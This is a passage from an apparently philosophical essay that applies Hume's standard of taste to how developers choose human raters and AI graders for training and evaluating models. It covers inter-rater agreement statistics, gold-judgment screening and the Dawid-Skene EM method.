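For Riggle, someone who can't form attachments like these has a defective sensibility. The ideal critic must therefore be able to love some works, but he can't love everything lovable, from ball gowns to death metal. Riggle also doubts that he could imagine loving the rest, because strong attachments seem to limit what people can imagine loving. One of his reviewers mentioned Marty Friedman, the former guitarist of the metal band Megadeth, who took up Japanese pop. Riggle replies that Friedman moved to Japan,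 learned the language, and lost interest in metal when he took up pop, so he exchanged one love for another rather than holding both at once.

Perhaps the critic could set his own loves aside, as a fair judge does. Riggle finds this more promising, but suspects that people who do so lose something essential to appreciation. Sometimes they do, but attachments can also ruin appreciation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Phrynichus staged a tragedy in Athens about the fall of Miletus barely two years after the Persians took the city. The audience burst into tears and fined him a thousand drachmas for reminding them of it. Spectators less attached to Miletus might have appreciated the play more.

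Riggle doesn't regard his case against the ideal critic as conclusive, but he suggests that people with style may be a better model. They let what they love guide what they look for, and confine themselves to things they could come to love. Following their example would protect Nora's attachment to a song her grandmother used to sing, if two years of quartets threatened to spoil it. It would help her less in deciding whether to try the quartets, because she can't yet tell whether she could love them, just as Marty Friedman probably couldn't have told at fifteen that he would love Japanese pop.

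Riggle also allows that true judges could be the right people to settle disputes about merit, even if nobody should try to live like them. Hume never said anyone should. Nora could accept the judges' verdict that the quartets are better and keep listening to her songs.

### What to believe, what to like and what to try

If Nora accepts that verdict, she is deferring about what to believe. Some philosophers think people should judge beauty only for themselves, but Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, argues that taking someone's word about aesthetic matters is like taking an expert's word and differs from relying on ordinary testimony. Nora can ask almost anyone the way to the concert hall, but she needs someone with a trained ear to tell her whether the quartets are any good. If such a person tells her they are great, she can reasonably believe it before she enjoys them, as she might believe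 a mathematician who says a proof is elegant.

Nora can't defer about what to like in the same way, because she can't enjoy a quartet by deciding to. She could pretend to enjoy it, but she would get none of the reward that Levinson promised her, and she would mislead anyone who relied on her enthusiasm. Riggle contrasts a world in which everyone truly loves the same things with a "poser world", in which many people only pretend to.

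She risks much less by deferring to critics about what to try. Listening to a quartet takes only an evening, so even a modest chance of enjoying it is a good enough reason. She would need better evidence before giving it two years, and could get some from a short trial. A friend could choose two movements she doesn't know, one from a late Beethoven quartet and one from a quartet that critics consider mediocre, and play her each of them ten times over a month without naming them. Familiarity alone might make her fonder of both, but if she warmed to the Beethoven much more, she would have some evidence that the critics could predict her taste.

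## How the choice of raters changes verdicts on AI-made work

Nora can ignore the critics, and at worst she misses some music she would have loved. A company that trains a model on raters' choices can't ignore its raters, because the model will learn the preferences of whoever the company hires. How carefully the company must choose raters depends on whether different raters would judge the same work differently.

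### Writers against models

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers and three language models imitate 50 admired authors, including Virginia Woolf, Ernest Hemingway and Sally Rooney. Almost all the writers had or were studying for an American postgraduate degree in creative writing (an MFA). For each task, a writer received twenty excerpts by one author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage by that author. The writer then wrote a new version of the passage in 200 to 450 words. Three writers did this for each author, producing 150 human texts.

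In the in-context prompting condition, Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and excerpts that the writers received. In the fine-tuning condition, they bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works, except for the passage it would have to imitate.

Judges then compared a human version and an AI version of the same passage, without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written version. In another, they also saw the original passage and chose the version closer to the author's style. The expert judges were the 28 writers themselves, who never judged their own texts. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three experts and five lay judges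 considered each pair, and the majority decided.

| Pairs in which the majority preferred the human text | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Someone who asked only the experts would conclude that the human writers were much better than the prompted models, but someone who asked only the lay judges would find the two about equal. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but when the AI writing came from the prompted models, they preferred it in only 84 of 150 pairs. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in six.

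After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges preferred it in 68.9%. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, but with only 90 pairs, the test could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The comparison also no longer included imitations of Woolf, Hemingway and the other dead authors.

These percentages are shares of pairs, not of judges, and a majority vote can make a slight preference look strong. If every lay judge had a 60% chance of choosing the AI text in each pair, a majority of five would choose it in about 68% of pairs. Since the models date from 2024, the results are better evidence about the judges than about how well current models write.

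### What the judges said they liked

Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge to explain each choice with snippets from the texts. Lay judges mostly preferred writing that flowed well, seemed organised and was easy to follow. They often called a text moving or powerful without saying what made it so. David Foster Wallace was famous for very long sentences, but one lay judge complained that those in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

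The experts wrote more than the lay judges, 126 words on average against 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives, the imagery and the syntax, and they marked texts down for repetition, overwriting and an affected voice. In one pair of texts, an expert praised one for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, which helped her picture the character. A lay judge found the same text hard to understand, had to reread it, and preferred the other for its simple language.

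The experts didn't always keep to these standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and showed them AI texts they had preferred. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had chosen what was easier over what was more original.

Many of the writers also lost confidence in their judgment when they learned they had chosen AI text. But a judge who prefers the AI text without knowing its source has made a mistake only if human authorship is part of what makes writing good. Hume would probably worry more about a judge who changed her verdict on the same words after learning who or what wrote them.

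### Measuring agreement

The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured this with kappa, which Hodgson used in a weighted form to check whether wine judges agreed with themselves. The basic version for two raters, Cohen's kappa, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pairs of raters each sort 100 poems into good and bad. In both pairs, the raters agree on 84 poems.

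| | First pair of raters | Second pair of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 42 | 82 |
| Both say "bad" | 42 | 2 |
| Only one rater says "good" | 8 + 8 | 8 + 8 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Each rater in the second pair calls 90 of the 100 poems good. If they labeled the poems at random in those proportions, both would say "good" about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the poems and "bad" about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. They actually agree on 84%, so their kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

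Real raters produce gaps like this too. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators sorted 90 peer reviews of scientific papers into low and high quality. They agreed on 84.4% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.64. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), annotators agreed 84.7% of the time about whether human reviewers' comments were correct, but their kappa was only 0.12.

Good raters can have a low kappa when nearly every item deserves the same answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided answers. Its annotators scored 0.81 on AC1, and the second pair of raters in the example would score 0.80.

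When two answers are about equally common, a kappa of 0.2 means that two raters agree 60% of the time, and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, the experts' kappas for writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, while the lay judges' ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. Two lay judges therefore agreed only a little more often than chance, which makes it hard to say that lay judges shared a preference. They may have been guessing, or they may have had firm but opposite tastes, and a majority vote among five judges would not show which.

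### Art and facts

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied which concepts language models can convey to one another in words. They also collected published figures on human agreement, some of which appear below, to see whether people agree about the same concepts.

| What people judged | Who judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a forum post discloses its author's medical condition | 3 annotators | 0.88 |
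| Whether a factual claim checks out | 5 annotators | 0.68 |
| Whether a story passes a test of its theme | 3 literary experts per story | 0.66 |
| Whether a story passes a test of its ending | 3 literary experts per story | 0.48 |
| How accurate a news article is | 3 fact-checkers | 0.38 |
| Whether a story passes a test of its coherence | 3 literary experts per story | 0.27 |
| How original a joke is | 3 comedians | 0.19 |

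People generally agree more about facts than about art, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another less than the literary experts did about endings. Judging an article's accuracy requires deciding which errors matter, much as judging a novel does. Spangher and colleagues warn that the highest agreement figures come almost entirely from trained coders following a fixed set of definitions, so some of the high agreement about facts may come from the instructions. The kappas they list for trained readers of prose match Chakrabarty and Dhillon's, but seem to come from the same experiment, so they don't independently confirm its results.

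Agreement among raters also depends on how precise a judgment the researchers ask for. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) reports agreement of 0.57 among volunteers and other annotators on whether tweets were humorous, but only 0.16 on how funny they were. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of raters. Agreement was higher among the eleven annotators who had each tagged more than a thousand tweets, at 0.63 and 0.26. Practice may have brought their judgments closer together, or people with a similar sense of humour may have been more likely to continue.

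One figure in the compilation looks like an exception. Ten poets who rated the creativity of 205 poems reached 0.83. But this describes how reliable the average of all ten was, not how well any two of them agreed. The usual formula for averages is

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the agreement between single raters. For ten poets to reach 0.83, r has to be only about 0.33. This helps Hume, because it means that judges who often disagree can still give a stable joint verdict. It also helps lay raters. If their r were 0.15, an average of 28 of them would be just as stable as the average of ten poets. The two averages could still rank the poems differently, and stability wouldn't show which ranking was better.

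### Two kinds of reader

If groups of readers want different things, a higher r doesn't make one group better than another. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) start from this idea in *The Reader is the Metric* to explain why some studies find that AI stories already rival human ones, while others find they fall well short. They suspected that the studies had used readers who value different things, and tested this on five existing collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers.

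The researchers first measured 17 features of every story, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changes. For each reader, they then trained a separate statistical model on pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently. The model used the differences in features to predict which story the reader had preferred. Finally, they grouped the readers by the features their models relied on.

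The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, rhetorical variety, and the rise and fall of emotion. These priorities resemble the reasons that Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges gave, and Marco and colleagues found them without relying on what readers say about themselves.

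The evidence that expertise causes the difference is weaker. Only one kind of reader judged each of the five collections. Business students judged film synopses, crowd workers judged more than a thousand short narratives, literature students judged stories written from a single prompt, and critics and writers judged two further sets. No expert scored the same stories as a lay reader, so the groups may differ partly because they read different things. For example, if every synopsis in a set is equally readable, readability can't predict which one a reader prefers, however much she values it.

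The weights also show only that a feature matters to a reader, not whether she likes it. A reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them could have identical profiles, much as Dora and Gus have the same CWS despite their opposite tastes. Marco and colleagues' features also leave out things like a story's framing or its allusions to other works, which critics may notice most.

### Professionals who disagree

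Experts disagree among themselves too. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues asked 28 professional designers, video editors and other creatives from 13 countries to judge AI-made work in five fields: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. For each prompt, an evaluator chose between four models' outputs two at a time, then rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

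Hopkins and colleagues report about 15,000 judgments. Their method section lists 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, which add up to 15,555, so the reported figure is right only if comments count as judgments. The number of comparisons also looks too high. Each set of four outputs makes six pairs to compare and, with three ratings per output, twelve ratings, so there should be half as many comparisons as ratings. The public files have this proportion, with 3,174 comparisons and 6,348 ratings (2,116 sets of three). Adding the 2,247 comments in the files brings the total to 11,769. Hopkins and colleagues may have counted each comparison twice, once for each model in it. All the judgments come from only 28 people.

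The evaluators agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how good it looked, though Hopkins and colleagues don't give separate agreement figures for the two. They agreed strongly about obvious failures such as illegible text. When every output was good enough to use, they relied more on taste, and one described choosing by "what looks the best in my eyes".

Agreement therefore depended on what evaluators were judging. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when evaluators' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For advertising images, it rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for nearly finished work, where evaluators talked much more about typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by the last stage all four models were producing pages that worked. Hume would expect this, since people easily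 agree that Milton is better than Ogilby but not on whether Ovid is better than Horace.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that developers should make models reliable where professionals agree, and let users steer them where professionals differ. This is sensible if the disagreements come from taste. But some may come from tired or careless rating, as when the wine judges gave the same wine a bronze medal and then a gold. Hopkins and colleagues don't describe any test in which evaluators rated the same output twice, so developers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

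### Why experts and lay readers differ

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts may have had more delicacy than the lay judges. They could point to the lines that bothered them, and two experts often picked the same line, which is unlikely if they were imagining faults. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that had made the prompted models' writing recognizable as AI-made. If so, the experts may have stopped preferring the human texts because they found less wrong with the AI ones.

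But people with similar schooling can also notice the same things because their teachers told them to. All 28 experts lived in the United States, and nearly all came from MFA programmes, where "show, don't tell" was once a slogan. Two of them criticised the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. The human texts also came from this group, so the experts may have favoured the kind of prose they write themselves. They preferred the fine-tuned model, which rules out simple loyalty to human authors, but that model had learned from the kind of acclaimed literary fiction that MFA students study.

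Perhaps the groups were answering different questions. "Which is better written?" can mean "Which is easier to read?" or "Which took more skill?", and a lay judge who picks the clearer text has answered the first one correctly. The results for style give this some support. The question about style was more definite because judges compared each text with the original, and the gap between experts and lay judges on the prompted models shrank from 39 percentage points to 19. But a gap remained and the lay judges still agreed with one another very little, so the vague question is probably not the whole explanation.

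An experimenter could check this by asking experts and lay readers which text is easier to follow, which they would rather keep reading and which shows more skill. If the two groups gave similar answers to each question, delicacy or training would have little left to explain.

To test for delicacy, she could give both groups the earlier test with damaged copies of admired passages, which contain small planted faults such as a narrator who knows something he couldn't. She could then point out the faults to lay readers who missed them and ask for their verdicts again. Some readers may change their minds only to please her, so she should also point out invented faults to a comparison group. If readers change their verdicts much more often after hearing about real faults than invented ones, they probably already shared the experts' preferences and had only missed what the experts saw.

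The influence of MFA programmes is harder to isolate. A researcher would need judges who find planted faults as well as MFA graduates do but learned to read elsewhere, such as editors of romance novels or critics trained in Nigeria or Japan. If these judges prefer the same texts as the graduates, the preference doesn't depend on one school. If they notice the same features but like ones that the graduates dislike, the graduates' verdicts reflect one trained taste among several. The researcher could also teach lay readers the rules of an MFA workshop for a month. If their verdicts moved towards the graduates' but they got no better at finding faults, they would have learned what to approve of without learning to notice more.

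Until someone runs tests like these, a developer who screens raters by their agreement with MFA graduates won't know whether she has selected them for delicacy or for belonging to the same school. In either case, she can expect the raters she keeps to share the graduates' verdicts.

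## Choosing AI raters by agreement with gold judgments

*Artificial Aesthetics* describes training on human feedback as "effectively industrializing Hume's standard". That would require the thousands of people paid to rate answers to be true judges, but the paper only presumes that they are experts. As an indirect check, it proposes that readers should agree about what models write if training has given the models a universal standard of taste. In its experiment, 117 people compared answers from four models, and their criteria depended on the question they were asked. People choosing a model for "beauty" favoured short, direct answers, while people choosing one for their own use favoured originality and good prose.

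This check can't tell us who the raters were. Readers might agree about the answers because the raters shared popular tastes, or disagree because the readers themselves lack practice or delicacy. It is more useful to look at how developers choose raters. A developer who uses gold judgments follows roughly four steps:

1. She writes gold items, such as pairs of texts with the better one marked, or finds someone else to write them.
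2. Applicants judge the same items without seeing the gold answers.
3. She sets a cut-off and hires the applicants who reach it.
4. She keeps checking the raters during the work, by hiding more gold items among the ordinary ones or having senior staff review samples.

### Three ways to hire

OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a language model that it trained on raters' choices in 2022, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. OpenAI also compared applicants' rankings of model outputs with its researchers' rankings, and scored the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. It didn't claim to have found people with good taste. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and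 they tested applicants partly on whether they could spot sensitive speech, which doesn't require good taste in prose.

In the same year, by Coyne's account, Anthropic picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. It let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set of judgments.

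A crowd is wise in this way only if its members are right more often than wrong. If 101 raters each independently pick the better of two texts 60% of the time, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time, but if they each pick it only 40% of the time, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time. Anthropic could hire its raters without gold judgments, but it would have needed some independent reference to know whether they were right more often than wrong.

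The consortium behind PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, screened raters more thoroughly. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a recruitment test in which applicants scored model answers, corrected faulty Polish, wrote better answers and explained their low scores. Seventy people applied, and the consortium chose among them by how consistent they were with gold evaluations, how clearly they justified their scores and how well they knew the subject.

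All the raters, including the consortium's own staff, then judged 100 gold-labelled samples. They got individual reports on their mistakes and discussed them in groups. Only those whose agreement with expert labels met the project's thresholds could start work. Since the feedback came before the final decision, some raters may have qualified by learning the experts' standard rather than already sharing it. Senior raters later spot-checked each batch for odd scores, too many ties and signs of fatigue.

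Such care makes sense because one rater's odd preference could affect several training pairs. When a rater ranks four answers from best to worst, the developer gets six pairs to train on. The consortium turned 8,757 rankings into 55,067 pairs, about 96% of its preference data.

These three cases may not be typical. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found limited detail about how the companies select and train raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect their choices. Some of these companies may well have hired critics Hume would have admired, but outsiders can't check. Of the three cases, OpenAI hired people who resembled its researchers, and Anthropic hired people who were good at conversation. The Polish consortium comes closest to Hume, because it tested people's feeling for language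 and gave them some practice. Even so, it told raters to rank answers mainly by correctness and helpfulness, and to consider style only when those didn't settle the ranking.

### What a pass mark does

Suppose a developer writes 20 gold pairs of poems and hires every applicant who picks the gold answer in at least 15. An applicant's true agreement, p, is the share of all such pairs, not just these 20, in which she would pick the gold answer. The formula for the triangle test gives her chance of passing, with 20 rounds instead of 12 and p in place of the guesser's one in three. The table compares this test with one of 100 pairs and a pass mark of 75.

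| True agreement with the gold | Chance of passing with 20 pairs | Chance of passing with 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

The short test is good at catching people who guess, but poor at telling a 70% rater from an 80% one. This matters most when good applicants are rare. Suppose 100 people apply, and 80 of them agree with the gold judgments 70% of the time and the other 20 agree 80%. About 33 people from the first group and 16 from the second would pass the short test, so two-thirds of the new raters would fall below the 75% agreement the developer wanted. About 13 from the first group and 18 from the second would pass the long test.

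Repeating a short test can make things worse. If the developer gives raters 20 new pairs every month and dismisses anyone who scores below 15, an 80% rater has about a 27% chance of staying six months. Adding up the results would be fairer. If the developer waits six months and requires 90 out of 120, the same rater has about a 93% chance of staying, and a 70% rater has about a 14% chance.

Testing a rater on more pairs measures its agreement with the gold answers more precisely, but doesn't show whether those answers are right. Suppose 20 of the 100 gold answers are wrong. A rater that judges every pair correctly will score 80, and a rater that makes the same 20 mistakes as the person who wrote the gold answers will score 100. If the developer raises the pass mark to 85 to improve quality, she rejects the better rater. With 1,000 pairs and the same error rate, she would reject it with more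 confidence.

### What are raters for?

Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants from her raters. Coyne distinguishes three models of their role. Raters might, for example, have to choose between two AI-written elegies.

- On the extension model, they should choose the elegy that the designers would choose. They save the designers time, and the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree.
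- On the evidence model, their choice gives the designers a reason to believe something, either that one elegy is better or that the public would prefer it.
- On the authority model, their choice gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which represents the population and can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

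The circularity is harmless on the extension model if the designers write the gold judgments themselves. A restaurant owner who wants the food to taste like hers can reasonably hire only cooks who season it as she does. Gold judgments from experts are also harmless if the designers have decided to follow those experts. The other sources suit this model less well. A consensus among raters reflects other people's taste, which may differ from the designers', and famous works or planted flaws are useful only if the designers admire those works or mind those flaws.

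The owner would be wrong to advertise her cooks' approval as independent proof that the food was good. Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for this kind of mistake, in which a company's public account of its raters doesn't match how it uses them. Calling InstructGPT's raters true judges would be the same mistake, even if someone other than OpenAI made the claim.

Coyne recommends the extension model for style, or a mixture of extension and evidence. He argues that there is no fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that designers have a right to decide how their product sounds. Hume could accept this about tone, since choosing a tone is like choosing between Ovid and Horace, but not about all of style, because he thinks some writing really is worse. If the designers like clichés, raters chosen for agreeing with them will teach the model to produce more clichés.

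On the authority model, the circle doesn't matter, wherever the gold judgments come from. Suppose a city asks 200 randomly chosen residents to choose between two AI-designed murals for its station. Nobody has to prove that the residents are good judges, because they get a say as representatives of the people who will walk past the mural every day. A gold test would do harm, because if the council first excluded everyone who disagreed with its architects about 20 other murals, the vote would mostly reflect the architects' taste. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent" for this reason. But the residents' vote can't replace Hume's standard, because it only decides which mural goes up, not which is better.

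Real projects can mix these roles. Kocoń and colleagues say that preference data should reflect "collective human judgment" and Polish social norms, yet their consortium admitted only raters who agreed sufficiently with experts. This test is reasonable for grammar and facts but riskier for controversial questions, because it may exclude people whose views the experts hadn't considered. Coyne calls such conflicts self-defeat, and he advises developers to avoid gold labels when they want evidence about a community's preferences.

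This advice is too strict in one case. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good at detecting what a community thinks. A developer could test applicants for this skill by asking 2,000 readers which of two poems they prefer, then asking the applicants to predict the result. The survey result is a gold judgment that doesn't depend on the applicants, so the test isn't circular. It finds people who know the public's taste, which is different from having good taste.

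### Five sources of gold

The circle can be vicious when raters are supposed to provide evidence of which works are good, the role that most resembles a true judge's. The source of the gold judgments then matters a great deal.

If the designers write the gold judgments from their own taste, they hire people who already agree with them and then treat that agreement as evidence. In the two-camp example, if critic 1 writes the gold judgments, critics 2 and 3 will pass, and critics 4, 5 and 6 will fail. When critics 2 and 3 then praise work B, the designers learn nothing that critic 1 couldn't have told them.

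Gold judgments from experts avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose the experts. If the developer chooses them by their reputation with other experts, Kivy's regress begins again. Their judgments are more convincing when someone has tested the experts without using their verdicts, for instance by giving them the same text twice or hiding the author's name. Even then, a rater may match the experts because she went to the same kind of school, as the comparison of MFA graduates with lay readers suggested.

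Gold judgments set by consensus look more democratic. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used them to check whether people understood a difficult task, which was to label themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In a pilot for the New York quotes, 15 people labelled the same 19 quotes. The researchers picked four test questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 had agreed, and hid two of them in each later annotator's set of 20 quotes.

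Later annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, but one or two of the original 15 people, or 7% to 13%, had also given the other answer. Annotators who failed a check may have been careless, or they may have shared the minority view from the pilot. Schroeder and colleagues used the questions only as a minimum test of understanding, which seems fair for labels of this kind. If used to test taste, the same method would exclude anyone with an unpopular preference, including Sancho's kinsmen, whom everyone laughed at until the key was found.

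A consensus can also arise by luck when a developer searches a large set of items for the ones with the most agreement. If 15 raters chose between the poems in each of 400 pairs by tossing a coin, about three pairs would have at least 13 votes for the same poem. The developer can catch this by testing the selected pairs on new raters, but if they agree too, that only confirms that the preference is common.

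Using long-admired works can avoid the circularity, because their reputation doesn't depend on the designers or the applicants. A developer could reuse the test with pairs of admired and forgotten poems, but paid raters work at home and can look up a line online, so she would need obscure translations or a supervised test. People who do well may also simply like old-fashioned poetry, and a reward model trained on their choices would then prefer old-fashioned answers. And if schools taught both the original admirers and the applicants which poems to admire, the test would still be circular.

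Planted flaws, such as a narrator who mentions a letter he hasn't read yet, are the best test of whether a rater notices details, because the developer knows they are there, like the key in Hume's cask. They don't show how much a flaw matters, and they work less well when the flaw is a matter of taste. A developer who plants a florid adjective, for example, has to assume that readers of good taste dislike florid adjectives.

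A developer can combine these sources. Coyne mainly recommends splitting rating into separate questions and choosing the right kind of rater for each. The developer might then use planted flaws for coherence, her own judgments for tone and a survey for what the public finds offensive.

Raters may not judge each quality separately. In the experiment in *Artificial Aesthetics*, people scored each answer for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality, but the scores tended to rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor explained 63.2% of the variation. Perhaps the clear answers were also the well-written ones, or perhaps people formed a general impression and repeated it in all five scores. Planting flaws could again help the developer tell which. The developer could damage only the rhythm of a passage, leaving its meaning as clear as before, and see whether raters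 also lower their scores for clarity.

### When the rater is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because models are much cheaper than people. A developer then has to validate the model, usually by comparing its verdicts with human ones.

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade writing by 14 models, including GPT-5.2 itself. To check the grader, they recruited 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing and trained them with written guidelines. The annotators scored nine models' attempts at each of 200 tasks from 1 to 5. Across pairs of these texts, the grader's choice of the better one matched the annotators' 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the type of task.

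This result is impressive, but it depended heavily on the reference text that the grader was given for each task, an example of how the task should turn out. When Feng and colleagues removed the references, agreement on pieces written from scratch fell from 92% to 56%, not far above the 50% that chance would give if there were no ties.

Other models had already helped select much of that gold data. Feng and colleagues collected professional writing, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet score it, and discarded anything below 4 out of 5. Claude's scores would exclude about a fifth of the 5,636 texts from a website for professional Chinese writers. The researchers then compared the human references blind with attempts by three other models, and used a model's text instead in the 10.5% of cases where it seemed better. Another model then used the resulting references to grade models. If Claude gives low scores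 to an unusual but excellent style, that style is likely to be missing from the references, and the grader may penalise it.

Using scores from 36 human annotators partly breaks this circle, but we still need a reason to count those people's preferences. Their years of writing suggest some discernment, but the experienced wine judges showed that discernment still has to be tested. Training the annotators may also have raised their agreement with the model. If the annotators' guidelines and the grader's instructions describe the same qualities as good, a person and a model can agree just by following them.

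Errors can build up along such a chain. Suppose a company's raters agree with its experts on 80% of pairs, and its AI grader agrees with the raters on 90%. The grader could then agree with the experts on anywhere from 70% to 90% of pairs. No one could tell from either percentage whether the experts were wrong about some pairs.

The human labels may not be independent of the model. In their main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had some annotators label quotes unaided and showed others GPT-4's suggestions first. They scored GPT-4's labels against each group's majority verdicts using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions.

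The suggestions also changed what the researchers would have concluded about the conversations. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people in New York based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The suggestions may have helped annotators notice quotes they would otherwise have missed, as a good critic does. But researchers can't test whether GPT-4 is right by comparing its answers with those of people who have already seen them.

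Hidden gold questions didn't reveal the influence. Annotators who saw suggestions failed about as many of the understanding checks as those who didn't, presumably because the checks used easy quotes on which nearly everyone agreed. Someone can answer two easy questions correctly and still copy the model on the other 18. The annotators were crowdworkers labelling themes, and critics judging poems might resist the suggestions more, but this needs testing, since even wine students smelled raspberries in white wine.

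Checking a model's labels against a second model's wouldn't help much either. The labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's F1 against the unaided annotators. Models may share tendencies that people don't have, so their agreement is weak evidence that their labels are right.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by collecting human verdicts before anyone sees the AI grader's, and by testing the grader on planted flaws, as she would test a person. If it can't tell an admired passage from a copy with a ruined rhythm, she can reject the grader without consulting any raters. But passing this test doesn't show whether she should trust its preference between two undamaged poems. She can ask human raters which poem they prefer, but she first has to decide which raters to ask.

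## Choosing raters without gold judgments

A researcher who has only the raters' verdicts, and no gold judgments, can still estimate how good the raters are, using methods that statisticians and anthropologists devised for questions whose answers they didn't know. She needs to know which works are good to grade the raters, and how good the raters are to judge the works, so one method alternates between the two. She guesses which works are good, grades the raters against that guess, uses the grades to improve the guess, and repeats this until the results stop changing.

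### Grading raters and works together

This method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records, even when the patient's "true" answer isn't available. They assumed that there is a true answer and that each observer has fixed error rates. Applied to poems, the model supposes that every poem really is good or bad, and that each rater has two unknown rates:

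- a, the chance that she approves a good poem
- b, the chance that she approves a bad poem

A perfect rater has a = 1 and b = 0. For a rater who tosses a coin, both are 0.5.

The developer first gives each poem a probability, g, of being good. She might use the share of raters who approve it. She then works out each rater's rates as if those probabilities were right:

a = total g of the poems the rater approves ÷ total g of all the poems

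b = total (1 − g) of the poems the rater approves ÷ total (1 − g) of all the poems

She also takes the average of g over all the poems, p, as her estimate of how common good poems are. Then she uses the raters' rates to work out a new g for each poem:

G = p × (a for every rater who approves the poem) × (1 − a for every rater who doesn't)

B = (1 − p) × (b for every rater who approves the poem) × (1 − b for every rater who doesn't)

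new g = G ÷ (G + B)

G is the chance that a poem is good and gets exactly these verdicts, and B is the chance that it is bad and gets them. Dawid and Skene call the procedure, the EM algorithm, "slow but sure". Each round makes the estimates fit the verdicts at least as well as before, but the final answer can depend on the first guess.

### Four raters against three

Suppose seven raters judge six poems. Raters 1 to 4 approve only A, B and C, and raters 5 to 7 approve only D, E and F. The developer first estimates each poem's chance of being good as the share of raters who approve it, which is 4/7 for A, B and C and 3/7 for D, E and F.

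| | Raters 1–4: a and b | Raters 5–7: a and b | Chance that A, B and C are good | Chance that D, E and F are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 57% | 43% |
| Round 1 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.43 and 0.57 | 88% | 12% |
| Round 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.12 and 0.88 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| End | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 100% | 0% |

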